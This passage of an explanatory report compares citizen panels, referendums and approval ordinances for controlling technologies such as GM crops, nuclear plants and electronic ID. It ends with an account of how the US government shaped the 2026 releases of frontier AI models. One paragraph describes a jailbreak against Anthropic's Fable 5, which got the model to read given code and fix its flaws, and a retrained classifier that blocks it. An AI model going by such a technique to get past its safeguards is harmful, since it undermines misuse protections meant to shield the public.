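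Levidow thinks the 1987 conference mattered more for what followed it. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Danish regulators came under steady pressure to consider how modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole, and Denmark then pressed the EU to include the same questions in its risk assessments. The EU agreed in the late 1990s. If the conference contributed to that change, this was a bigger achievement than steering a research budget. But environmental groups, which had public funding and allies on parliament's environment committee, were asking the same questions throughout, and nobody has separated their contribution from the panel's.

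### The end of the Board's subsidy

The Board depended on state funding. Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology* puts its annual subsidy at about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million), a third of which went on technology assessment by experts and citizens. At the costs Hendriks gives, a single conference could use an eighth to a third of that assessment money, which may be one reason the Board rarely held more than two a year.

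The Danish state withdrew the Danish Board of Technology's subsidy in its 2012 budget. The Board survived as an independent non-profit foundation that has to find funding for its projects. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), a comparison of the bodies that assess technology for parliaments, classes Denmark from that year as a country where parliament, science and society take part in technology assessment. In the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, the government takes part as well.

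The cut shows how weak the conferences' political protection was, though it doesn't prove they were useless, since governments also close useful programs to save money. Danish politicians had praised the model for years and other countries had copied it, yet a budget decision was enough to end its public funding. An approval ordinance is harder to remove through a budget cut because it is a law and the council itself makes the decisions, although a city can still understaff it, as San Francisco did.

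### Austria's conference on genetic data

The Austrian conference of 2003 followed the Danish procedure closely but had no visible effect on policy. It was the country's second such conference and the first with national ambitions. The Austrian Council, which advised the government on research and technology, paid for it as one of 40 projects in a campaign to improve the public image of science. A public relations agency ran the conference.

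According to Seifert, the agency had never organised a consensus conference and wanted the experience because it expected a market for them. The subject mattered less to the organisers, who considered nuclear energy, traffic and stem cell research but dropped all three as too controversial. They settled on genetic data, which was not in public dispute in Austria and had no decision pending. An expert from Austria's main technology assessment institute at first refused to take part, objecting that a commercial agency was running the conference to win acceptance for science. The expert later joined.

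The agency invited 4,000 people at random. Of these, 105 applied and 12 became the panel. After two workshops and two days of questioning experts, the panel recommended:

- compulsory provision of psychological counselling for patients who receive a grave diagnosis
- better public education about genetic data, and public support for independent research
- cautious rules for mass screening and the highest standards of data protection
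- a lower age limit for voluntary genetic testing.

The panel gave its report to the Council's chairman and then to the head of parliament, who promised to pass it on to members. Parliament never mentioned it. Seifert searched the press online and found five articles in three daily newspapers. One relevant law, on reproductive medicine, was about to change, but the topics that might have affected it, such as stem cell research, had been left off the agenda because they were considered too contentious or there wasn't enough time.

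A few years before the panel, in the late 1990s, a mass campaign against genetically modified food in Austria produced the second-largest popular initiative in the country's history, and the government responded with very strict rules. Seifert attributes that result to public pressure rather than to any deliberative exercise. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel because few people were arguing over its subject, although the organisers had chosen the subject for that reason.

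### Britain's GM Nation? debate

Britain's GM Nation? debate had the opposite problem, because by 2003 almost everyone with an interest in genetically modified crops had taken a side. Protesters had attacked field trials, and the government could not decide whether to permit a herbicide-tolerant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. An official advisory commission had recommended a broad public debate, and the government agreed to pay for one but promised only to take public opinion into account "as far as possible".

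Unlike a consensus conference, GM Nation? consisted of several hundred meetings open to anyone, which drew more than 20,000 people in the summer of 2003, along with closed focus groups. Alongside it, the government commissioned an expert panel to review the science and officials to review the costs and benefits. This was meant to keep the public's views separate from technical questions, but participants ignored the division. Some compared the government's assurances about GM crops with its claims about weapons in Iraq, and wondered whether it would ignore the public again.

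Most people at the meetings were critical or sceptical. An industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the debate. The organisers had foreseen this objection and screened activists out of the focus groups to hear from people with no settled opinion. Levidow criticises the screening for treating citizens who have informed themselves as less representative than those who haven't. But the industry had a point about the open meetings, because people who give up an evening to discuss modified crops are unlikely to have average views. The same is true of people who attend a council hearing on license plate readers.

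The debate's final report found widespread unease and little support for growing the crops commercially soon. In March 2004 the government nevertheless agreed in principle to the maize, with conditions, and opposed modified beet and oilseed rape. For each crop, the decision matched the results of the government's own earlier farm trials. The herbicides used on the beet and rape had harmed wildlife more than conventional weed control, while those used on the maize had harmed it less. The maker of the maize abandoned it within weeks, blaming the conditions, so British farmers grew none of the three crops. If the debate had an effect, it was probably to make ministers more cautious about the conditions.

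### Are panels just for show?

Critics of participatory technology assessment say that panels have no effect on decisions, and that governments use them to legitimise policies they have already chosen. Austria fits the first criticism well. France, where the government held a citizens' conference on genetically modified crops in 1998, is the clearer example of the second.

A parliamentary office organised the French conference, and its steering committee selected only scientists as experts. The panel asked for more public research, better labelling and wider participation in scientific advice, and some members wanted a moratorium until these were in place. The panel also proposed a citizens' commission inside the scientific advisory committee. The office's president then presented his own conclusions, in which he recommended keeping the citizens separate from the scientists. In June 1998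 the government announced stricter regulation along lines it was already considering. Levidow concludes that the conference helped to legitimise these reforms. Seifert quotes the researcher Jesper Lassen, who suggested that even in Denmark public assessment may have done more to secure a peaceful introduction of biotechnology than to shape it.

Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, replies that the critics expect the wrong thing from panels. In Hennen's view, a panel exists to inform representative government by helping politicians and the public weigh expert knowledge against social values, and its members take no part in the decision. Because the panel has no power to decide, it is free to discuss many concerns that citizens want to raise but that a body required to produce a legally watertight ruling would have to exclude.

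Hennen also points out that independent scientific advice rarely has a traceable effect on legislation either, and that nobody concludes from this that parliaments should stop taking it. The comparison is only partly fair, because scientific advisers don't usually tell the public that it is being given a say, while a government that invites citizens to spend eight days on a question raises expectations it may not intend to meet.

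Hennen responds to the charge of legitimisation by accepting that organisers can steer a panel through the choice of topic, experts and moderators, but argues that good practice and an independent host can prevent this. There is some evidence that sponsors don't get the verdicts they want. Hennen cites a comparison of seven citizen panels and conferences on modified food, and in all seven the lay participants asked for more precaution than the scientists and companies favoured. This shows that panels can be independent, although governments can still ignore them.

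Drawing on a European comparison of 16 participatory procedures, Hennen reports that a panel was more likely to influence politicians if it was held early, before the main interest groups had taken firm positions and when no decision was imminent, and if the body running it had a recognised role in advising parliament. GM Nation? was not early in this sense. The Austrian panel clearly was, but it had no effect, apparently because nobody in parliament was waiting for its report. The Danish gene technology conference took place during a political argument, with a vote approaching, yet it is the model's best success. There are too few cases to be sure, but a connection to the people who decide seems to matter more than an early start.

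Hennen explains persuasively what panels are for, but also concedes that they are not a form of approval. By the standard applied to the ordinances, a panel constrains a technology only when someone with power acts on its report. A few governments have promised in advance to follow the public's verdict, but Denmark's parliament never made that promise.

### How panels compare with approval ordinances

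| | Danish consensus conference | US approval ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once, sometimes before products exist | Before a purchase or new use, then usually in annual reports |
| Who takes part | About 14 lay people, chosen for variety from those who answer a random invitation | Elected councillors, a volunteer board in some cities, and whoever comes to the hearing |
| Who sets the question | The Board picks the topic and the panel writes the questions | The agency that wants the technology |
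| Deliberation | Eight days of study, questioning and drafting | A written report, sometimes a board review, and a public hearing |
| Power to stop deployment | None | A council vote in most cities |

Citizen panels can discuss a technology earlier than councils usually do under an ordinance. The Danes discussed gene therapy in 1995 and could have done so whether or not any hospital had a treatment to offer, while an ordinance usually comes into play once an agency has a product in mind. Councils have the advantage later because they can return to a technology as evidence builds up, as San Diego's did with its license plate readers, whereas a panel disbands after presenting its report.

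Neither method produces a representative public. The Danish invitations were random, but more than 90% of people declined them, as did over 97% in Austria. Fourteen people are also too few to represent a population statistically. But panel members are less partisan than the audience at a typical hearing, and they come from groups that seldom attend one. Unlike panel members, councillors are elected by voters, who can also remove them.

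A more important difference is who frames the question. An American city debates whether to accept a particular system on terms the police drafted. A Danish panel wrote its own questions and could ask whether anyone needed the technology at all, though the Board had picked the topic and the planning committee had picked the possible experts. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, a comparison of two 1998 conferences, concludes that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue.

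A German exercise in the early 1990s shows how the scope of an assessment can favour one side. About fifty representatives of industry, regulators, environmental groups and others met to assess herbicide-resistant crops. The environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers would consider only the crops' own risks and benefits. Critics therefore had to prove a risk, while supporters lost nothing if they failed to prove a benefit. The environmental groups walked out before the end, complaining among other things about the number of expert reports they had to read. San Diego's rule that police must list alternatives to surveillance partly addresses the same problem, though the police still get to describe the alternatives.

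The main strength of panels is the quality of their discussion. At the 2003 conference on environmental economics, the Danish panel heard economists defend putting a money value on nature and other experts attack the method. Blok found that the economists failed to convince the panel, largely because they did not reflect on the value judgements in their own work. Blok calls such events "expert dissent conferences" because they bring disagreements among specialists into the open. A council that depends on one department's report may never learn that specialists disagree. Privacy boards in Oakland and San Diego do some of this work, and they also remember what the police told them previously.

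Panels might not do as well at voting on whether to approve something. Hendriks notes that planning cells, a related German method with more participants, are less likely to succeed when the choice is yes or no or the issue is highly polarised. An approval decision is usually a yes-or-no choice, and the issue is often polarised too. Panels do better at proposing conditions, which is also how American councils have had most of their effect.

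The ordinances' clear advantage is that they let councils refuse a technology, but councils have seldom done so. Denmark's parliament had no obligation to follow its citizen panels, yet it withheld research money from animal gene technology after the first one. In both cases, elected politicians restricted a technology when a majority of them already had doubts about it. A panel can give such a majority better reasons and more precise conditions. Without such a majority, an ordinance at least requires politicians to vote in public, while a panel's report can go unread, as the Austrian one apparently did.

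## What happened when the public's verdict was binding?

Citizen panels left the decision to politicians. In a few other cases, the public's answer settled whether a technology went ahead, because the law required it or a leader had promised to follow it. Austria's 1978 referendum is probably the closest any public has come to refusing a finished technology. Voters decided whether to switch on a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube.

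### Austria's finished power station

The government had not wanted a vote. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant in the early 1970s, and over 30% didn't mind either way. Opposition grew nationwide from 1975. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, insisted that the conservative People's Party share responsibility for starting the reactor. In the summer of 1978 the People's Party leader broke off talks, saying that safety questions remained open. Kreisky's party had enough seats to go ahead alone, but it would have taken all the blame for a project that both parties had begun. A referendum offered a way to avoid that, and polls predicted a clear yes.

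The ballot asked whether parliament's law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which would allow the Zwentendorf plant to start operating, should take effect. On 5 November, 50.5% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Turnout was 64.1%. That evening the interior minister announced that the law had been rejected, according to Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *The year 1978*.

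Bayer thinks the People's Party mattered most to the result. It told its supporters to follow their consciences, and in districts where it was strong many of them stayed at home. Kreisky may also have hurt his own side by refusing to rule out resigning if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no that had nothing to do with reactors. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, disputes this. It cites a poll of 1,500 people in the summer of 1980, when Kreisky's job was no longer at stake, in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the poll can't show for certain which side was ahead, but it suggests that opposition had not depended on dislike of Kreisky.

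Parliament went further than the voters, who had refused permission for one plant. In December 1978 it unanimously passed a law that banned building nuclear power stations in Austria or starting existing ones (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1978).

The ban was an ordinary statute, so a later parliament could have repealed it, and supporters of the plant kept trying. In 1980 trade unions led a petition for repeal. Bayer reports that public opinion moved clearly in favour of nuclear power in the first half of the 1980s. Both large parties had said that only another referendum could reopen the question, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats proposed one. The vote in parliament was 91–90. According to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*, a majority of the chamber can put an ordinary law to a referendum, but the Social Democrats had committed to requiring a two-thirds majority for this one, so the proposal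 failed.

Bayer blames rivalry between the parties for this failure and finds no sign that the anti-nuclear movement, which had largely dissolved after 1978, influenced it. The referendum still mattered because it meant the reactor would stay off unless the parties reached a new agreement. The plant's owners decided to liquidate the company that month, a year before the Chernobyl disaster turned almost every leading Austrian politician against nuclear power. Parliament repeated the ban in a constitutional law in 1999, which made it much harder to repeal.

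Refusing a finished plant was expensive. Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *After the referendum* puts the total cost, including maintenance and liquidation, at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. The company that built it asked for compensation, but Austria's constitutional court, in VfGH (1986), upheld the ban without awarding any. The court reasoned that the company belonged entirely to public bodies, so no private owner had borne an unfair share of the loss. Private investors might have had a stronger claim.

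### Switzerland's two votes on electronic identity

In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures can force a binding referendum on a new federal law. Opponents used this right against a law on electronic identity, or e-ID, which would have let people prove online who they are. In March 2021, about 64% of voters rejected it, on a turnout of about 51%.

The main reason voters rejected the first law was fairly clear, although ballots don't record reasons. Private companies would have issued the e-ID, and many voters did not want them holding their identity data. The government therefore kept the law's aim but changed who would run the system. Under the second law, the state issues the e-ID, which is free and optional. Users choose where to store their credentials and which details to share, according to *Swiss Voters Approve New e-ID*, a summary by the law firm Homburger.

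Opponents forced a vote on this version too, with 55,344 valid signatures. Their objections had shifted to include state surveillance and the exclusion of people who can't easily use digital services, as Biometric Update's *Swiss endorse digital ID plan in narrow referendum approval* reports. On 28 September 2025 the law passed with 50.39% in favour on a turnout of 49.55%, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025). It won a majority in fewer than a third of the cantons, but Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) explains that only changes to the constitution need a majority of cantons as well as of voters.

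Support had risen by about 14 percentage points in four and a half years. Growing familiarity with digital services may explain some of the rise, but the redesign is the obvious explanation for much of it. By the standard applied to the American ordinances, the first vote constrained the technology, because it removed private issuers from a system that parliament had approved with them included.

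After the yes vote, the Federal Office of Justice announced on 30 June 2026 that the e-ID would not start that year, because recent advances in AI meant that it needed better protection against malicious software and deepfakes. La Télé's *Déploiement de l'e-ID retardé en raison de l'IA et de la sécurité* (2026) quotes the office as ranking security above the original timetable. By October there was a proposal to begin with a slimmed-down version, according to Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026). Voters had decided who would issue the e-ID but left officials to judge when it was safe enough to use, which few voters could have judged in September 2025.

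### A five-year pause that became twenty-five

Swiss citizens can also propose changes to the constitution. In November 2005 they voted on an initiative, brought by environmental, consumer and farming groups, to ban the commercial growing of genetically modified crops for five years. The government and parliament both recommended rejecting it. The initiative passed with 55.6% in favour, according to Times Higher Education (2005), on a turnout of about 42%.

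The ban stopped Swiss farmers from planting genetically modified crops. But researchers could still run field trials and shops could still sell genetically modified food, as the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains.

The five years should have ended in November 2010. Parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium, most recently to the end of 2030, without a popular vote on any extension. Opposition in parliament has been weak. In 2021 the lower house voted 144–27 for four more years and refused to exempt gene-edited plants, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. In 2025 it voted 153–42 for another five. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the government, which had opposed the original ban, asked for five years after the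 committee drafting the bill had proposed only two.

Supporters of the 2005 initiative argued that a pause would give scientists time to study the risks. By 2025, extending it was largely a way to give the government time to write rules. In 2022, Parliament had asked for a draft law by mid-2024 that would approve new breeding methods according to their risk. Swissinfo reported that drafting was slower than expected and that letting the moratorium expire would leave a legal vacuum. The public accepts a temporary refusal more easily than a permanent one, but when extensions are so easy to pass, a temporary refusal puts no pressure on officials to finish the rules.

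Swiss voters banned the growing of genetically modified crops for five years in 2005, and politicians then extended the ban by another twenty. It is therefore hard to credit the 2005 vote with keeping these crops out of Swiss fields today. Most voters may have agreed with the extensions, but there was no public vote on them.

### South Korea's citizens restart two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. When construction stopped that summer, they were 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon handed the decision to a panel of citizens and said he would respect its recommendation, though the law didn't require him to.

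The process lasted three months. A commission interviewed 20,006 people by phone and randomly drew a panel from them, and 471 members took part to the end. They studied material from both sides, attended a three-day debate, and answered surveys along the way. In size and purpose, this was closer to an opinion poll of people who had studied the issue than to a Danish consensus conference, where about 14 people write a report. The Korean panel had to choose what to do about two specific reactors, and the commission counted the members' answers.

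In the opening survey, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided. At the start of the final debate, the figures were about 45% and 31%. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that in the last survey, when the panel had to choose, 59.5% were for finishing and 40.5% for stopping. Both sides gained, but support for finishing grew nearly twice as much. The change was largest among people in their twenties, who began among the least supportive of finishing and ended with a majority in favour. The commission put the margin of error at 3.6 points, so chance in selecting the panel does not explain the majority.

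Moon accepted the verdict two days later and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. Work resumed, but Moon did not treat the result as approval of nuclear power in general, and his government continued to phase it out. He had some grounds for this, because 53% of the panel had also said the country should reduce its use of nuclear power. His government had suspended two other planned reactors, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, without convening a citizens' panel, and they stayed on hold until a later government revived them.

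Moon's compliance is weaker evidence than it seems. He could live with either verdict, which is probably why he could safely promise to accept the panel's decision. If the panel had voted to stop, he would have kept an election promise. Because it voted to continue, he avoided writing off more than a trillion won and could say that the people had released him from his pledge.

Critics said that the panel had too little time and that it neglected people who lived near the site. The second problem is inherent in the method, because a random national sample of 471 will include hardly anyone from the villages around one power station. The panel members were aware of this, and *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) found that concern for those residents was a significant theme in the final survey.

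### The Dutch vote that ministers could set aside

On 21 March 2018, the Netherlands held a referendum on the Intelligence and Security Services Act, a law giving its intelligence services wider powers to intercept communications. A 2015 statute let citizens request an advisory vote on most new laws, and the Dutch Electoral Council (2017) accepted 384,126 requests for this one as valid. The Council's *Results of the referendum on the Intelligence and Security Services Act* (2018) records 49.44% against, 46.53% for and 4.03% blank, on a turnout of 51.54%.

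This result obliged the government to reconsider the law, but did not stop it from taking effect. Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who supported the law, had promised to take the outcome seriously. His government made modest changes, including a commitment to keep interception as targeted as possible, and the law came into force on 1 May. That summer parliament abolished advisory referendums. WordDisk's *2018 Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act referendum* describes the result as completely disregarded, which is a slight overstatement. Bits of Freedom's *Final results show majority of Dutch citizens votes against dragnet surveillance law* (2018) had read the vote as a rejection of the law "in its current form". The government did change the law slightly, but the intelligence services still got nearly all of the powers that voters had rejected.

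Neither Rutte nor Moon was legally bound, but Moon had said in advance that he would follow the citizens' recommendation, while Rutte had said only that he would consider it.

| Decision | Turnout | Result | Force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978: start Zwentendorf? | 64.1% | 50.5% no | Binding on the law | Plant never ran |
| Switzerland 2005: five-year ban on growing modified crops? | About 42% | 55.6% yes | Binding, in the constitution | Parliament extended the ban to 2030 |
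| South Korea 2017: finish two reactors? | Panel of 471 | 59.5% yes | President's promise | Construction resumed |
| Netherlands 2018: for or against the intelligence law? | 51.5% | 49.4% against, 46.5% for | Advisory | Law took effect with small changes |
| Switzerland 2021: accept a privately issued e-ID? | About 51% | About 64% no | Binding on the law | Government redesigned it |
| Switzerland 2025: accept a state-issued e-ID? | 49.6% | 50.4% yes | Binding on the law | Launch delayed for security work |

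### Are direct votes a good way to decide?

Two of the binding votes were decided by less than one percentage point, so incidental factors could have changed the results. Switzerland held its second e-ID vote on the same day as a vote on abolishing a tax on homeowners. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* suggests that the tax question brought out conservative rural voters, which might explain why the e-ID nearly lost after polling at 59% eleven days earlier. Swiss citizens living abroad strongly favoured the e-ID, and without them the yes share would have been 50.14%, according to *Switzerland to introduce e-ID* (Rutz, 2025).

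Close results are a weakness of councils and parliaments too. Detroit's council renewed its gunshot detectors by one vote. Whether the losers accept the outcome seems to matter more, and in Austria they did, even though half the voters had wanted the plant.

Some countries require a minimum turnout to try to keep a small, unrepresentative group from deciding for everyone, but this can go wrong. The Dutch threshold was 30%. DutchNews.nl's *‘No’ vote has narrow lead in security service referendum, turnout over 50%* (2018) reported preliminary turnout of 53% where local elections took place on the same day and 30.5% elsewhere, so holding them together may have determined whether the referendum counted. In Lithuania in 2008, 91% of voters wanted to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running, but turnout was 48% and the law required 50%. Under such a rule, people who oppose a proposal can do better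 by staying at home than by voting against it.

Some good evidence supports the worry that voters don't understand the question. In 1979 a Swiss initiative to restrict nuclear power stations lost by 51.2% to 48.8%. In a survey straight afterwards, reported by Swissvotes, about 15% of no voters thought they had voted against nuclear power stations, when they had voted against restricting them. If that share held for all 965,927 no votes, about 145,000 people voted the wrong way, roughly three times the margin of defeat. Some yes voters may have made the opposite mistake. The initiative also needed a majority of cantons and lost in most of them, so it might have failed anyway. Still, the result was quite possibly not what most voters intended.

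Much of this confusion came from the wording, and better drafting would help. At Zwentendorf, voting no meant rejecting the plant. But clear wording doesn't inform voters about the issue, and South Korea's method is better at that. More than a third of respondents began with no opinion, and the panel had about a month to study the question. The drawback is that only the panel's 471 members could vote, on behalf of about 50 million people.

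The effect of campaign money is harder to judge because there are no good spending figures for these votes. The better-funded side does not always win. Naturschutzbund's *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*, an account from the plant's opponents, says they beat a publicity campaign worth millions, and the Swiss government and biotechnology industry lost in 2005. Spending may still have mattered, since the losing sides might have done worse without it. Voters can also choose less restraint, as San Francisco's did when they loosened review of police technology.

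A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show what people object to. Someone who voted no in Austria might have distrusted that reactor, nuclear power in general, or Kreisky. Parliament treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general and banned it. Swiss officials had an easier task in 2021 because one complaint dominated and they could test their interpretation in a second vote. The Dutch government could choose the interpretation that required the fewest changes. South Korea largely avoided the problem by asking its panel other questions alongside the main one, so Moon could finish the reactors and still claim support for using less nuclear power.

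### Why the verdicts held

What the public voted on stayed the same long enough for the verdict to apply. The Zwentendorf reactor was the same building after the vote as before, and the Swiss e-ID laws had final texts. If engineers had been able to turn the reactor into a different machine every few months, Austrians would have had to keep voting or let someone else decide whether their verdict still applied. A similar problem has begun to arise with Swiss crops. Gene editing was not a practical method in 2005, so parliament has had to decide whether a moratorium from that year should cover it.

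All three countries could also tolerate a delay. Swiss residents kept using their plastic identity cards between the two e-ID votes. Austria got its electricity elsewhere. Suspending the Korean reactors for three months cost about 100 billion won, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, or around 6% of what had already been spent on the project. A longer pause would have been harder to defend. A court later declined to cancel the construction permit in a lawsuit brought by opponents, partly because stopping work would cost more than a trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lawsuit to Cancel Shin-Kori Units 5 and 6... Dismissed in Appeal Trial*.

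The state could also enforce the public's verdict in these cases. Public bodies owned Zwentendorf, a state-controlled company was building the Korean reactors, and the Swiss government will issue the e-ID itself. Modified crops are privately owned, but they grow in open fields where inspectors can find them. No state could enforce its voters' verdict abroad, however. Austria's anti-nuclear movement had also demanded that neighbouring countries build no reactors near the frontier, but an Austrian referendum couldn't bind them. The government had to settle for an agreement under which Czechoslovakia would tell it about accidents.

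## Who decides today whether a frontier model is released?

As of December 2026, the company that builds a frontier model formally decides when to release it, and no US law requires it to get permission first. In practice, the government also influences the decision. In June, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already on the market, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to restrict the launch of another. Developers now have a strong reason to settle a major launch with officials beforehand, but neither Congress nor the public has a vote at any stage.

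### The developer's own decision

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws unknown to software makers. The company chose to give access only to a few operators of critical infrastructure, and it set aside $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before attackers had anything similar. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls this a reasonable choice but a poor basis for security, because no regulator could have demanded it and another company might choose differently. Reports soon emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

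Developers also stop releases late in the process. OpenAI pulled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 in September (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

A company can block the release of its own model as effectively as a council can block a streetlight camera. But the company can reverse its refusal at any time without a public vote, and the refusal doesn't bind its competitors.

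### Voluntary testing by CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST says the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the administration's AI plan.

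CAISI has no power of its own to block a release. If it finds a problem, the developer can launch anyway, much as San Diego's council could renew its use of license plate readers against its privacy board's advice. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Since June, when the department used those controls against Anthropic, developers have had to consider what might happen if they ignored CAISI's findings.

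### What the June executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gives the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmarking process to determine how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model".

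The order also directed several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the *other trusted partners*. Press reports usually describe them as a period before public release, which is a later stage. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the trusted partners before public release, and the government held up GPT-5.6 at that stage.

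The order covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order gives no role to Congress, the states or the public. It also bars interpreting its framework as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit to release a model.

### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the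 Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

The directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. This makes it a rare case of a government restricting a model's internal deployment, though the restriction was based on employees' nationality, not on what they were doing with the model.

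Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could do the same work without a jailbreak. It had also tested the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute for weeks before the launch. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could launch anything.

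Only one side's account of this dispute is public. The government may have had better reasons than the ones it gave Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check.

The intervention kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. The model returned on 1 July, after Anthropic retrained a classifier, a separate program that screens for misuse. According to the technology site Techopedia, CAISI verified that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. The intervention made people safer only if attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere, and Anthropic maintains that they could.

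### The GPT-5.6 episode

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the launch. It did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the number of customers to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

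The request reportedly followed concerns at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. They wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Techopedia also mentions a reported phone call in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. If the call went as described, it was effectively an order, but the report is second-hand and neither man has confirmed it on the record.

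On 26 June OpenAI launched the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as a limited preview. Accounts differ on what the government did with the list of customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved it. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman had told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

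Sharing a list with the government only notifies it, while requiring its approval lets it refuse any customer on the list. Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, since he was explaining a delay to his own employees and had little reason to exaggerate the government's role. A company in the middle of negotiations had an obvious reason to use a milder word in public.

OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. It said it cooperated because that looked like the fastest route to a full launch.

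CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July an unnamed source told reporters that the administration had approved the launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced the launch that night, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

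By the standard applied to the city ordinances, the government constrained GPT-5.6, because it delayed the release and limited initial access to about 20 companies. It is less clear whether the extra tests changed the model.

Most of the public information came from the developer. OpenAI disclosed that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. The company therefore placed the model below "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber risk. It had also run automated searches for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

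The government disclosed much less. TechSpot noted that its criteria for vetting customers were unclear, and Axios's report on the clearance mentions CAISI's testing but gives no results. In San Diego, residents can read the police's impact report on a camera before the council votes. The nearest equivalent for GPT-5.6 was a safety document that OpenAI released with the preview, after officials had already settled the terms.

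### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president has taken over the functions of a licensing authority: setting the standards a model must meet, choosing who gets it early, and deciding when the public may have it. In the think tank's view, several steps together created this system, rather than any single one. The export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI gave way two weeks later.

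OpenAI's statements support much of this. Altman wrote publicly on 26 June that the company was holding the preview "at the request of the US government" instead of the open launch it had planned. OpenAI can't have regarded the request as trivial, because it had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening. The White House's claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies is also hard to reconcile with the 12 June directive, which Anthropic treated as legally binding.

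The Commerce Department can use export controls against a model without breaching the executive order, because the order's ban on licensing applies only to the section that sets up the framework, and a later section leaves the departments' other legal powers intact. This weakens the think tank's claim that the administration's actions are "a stark contradiction" of the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer under pressure couldn't sue to enforce the word "voluntary".

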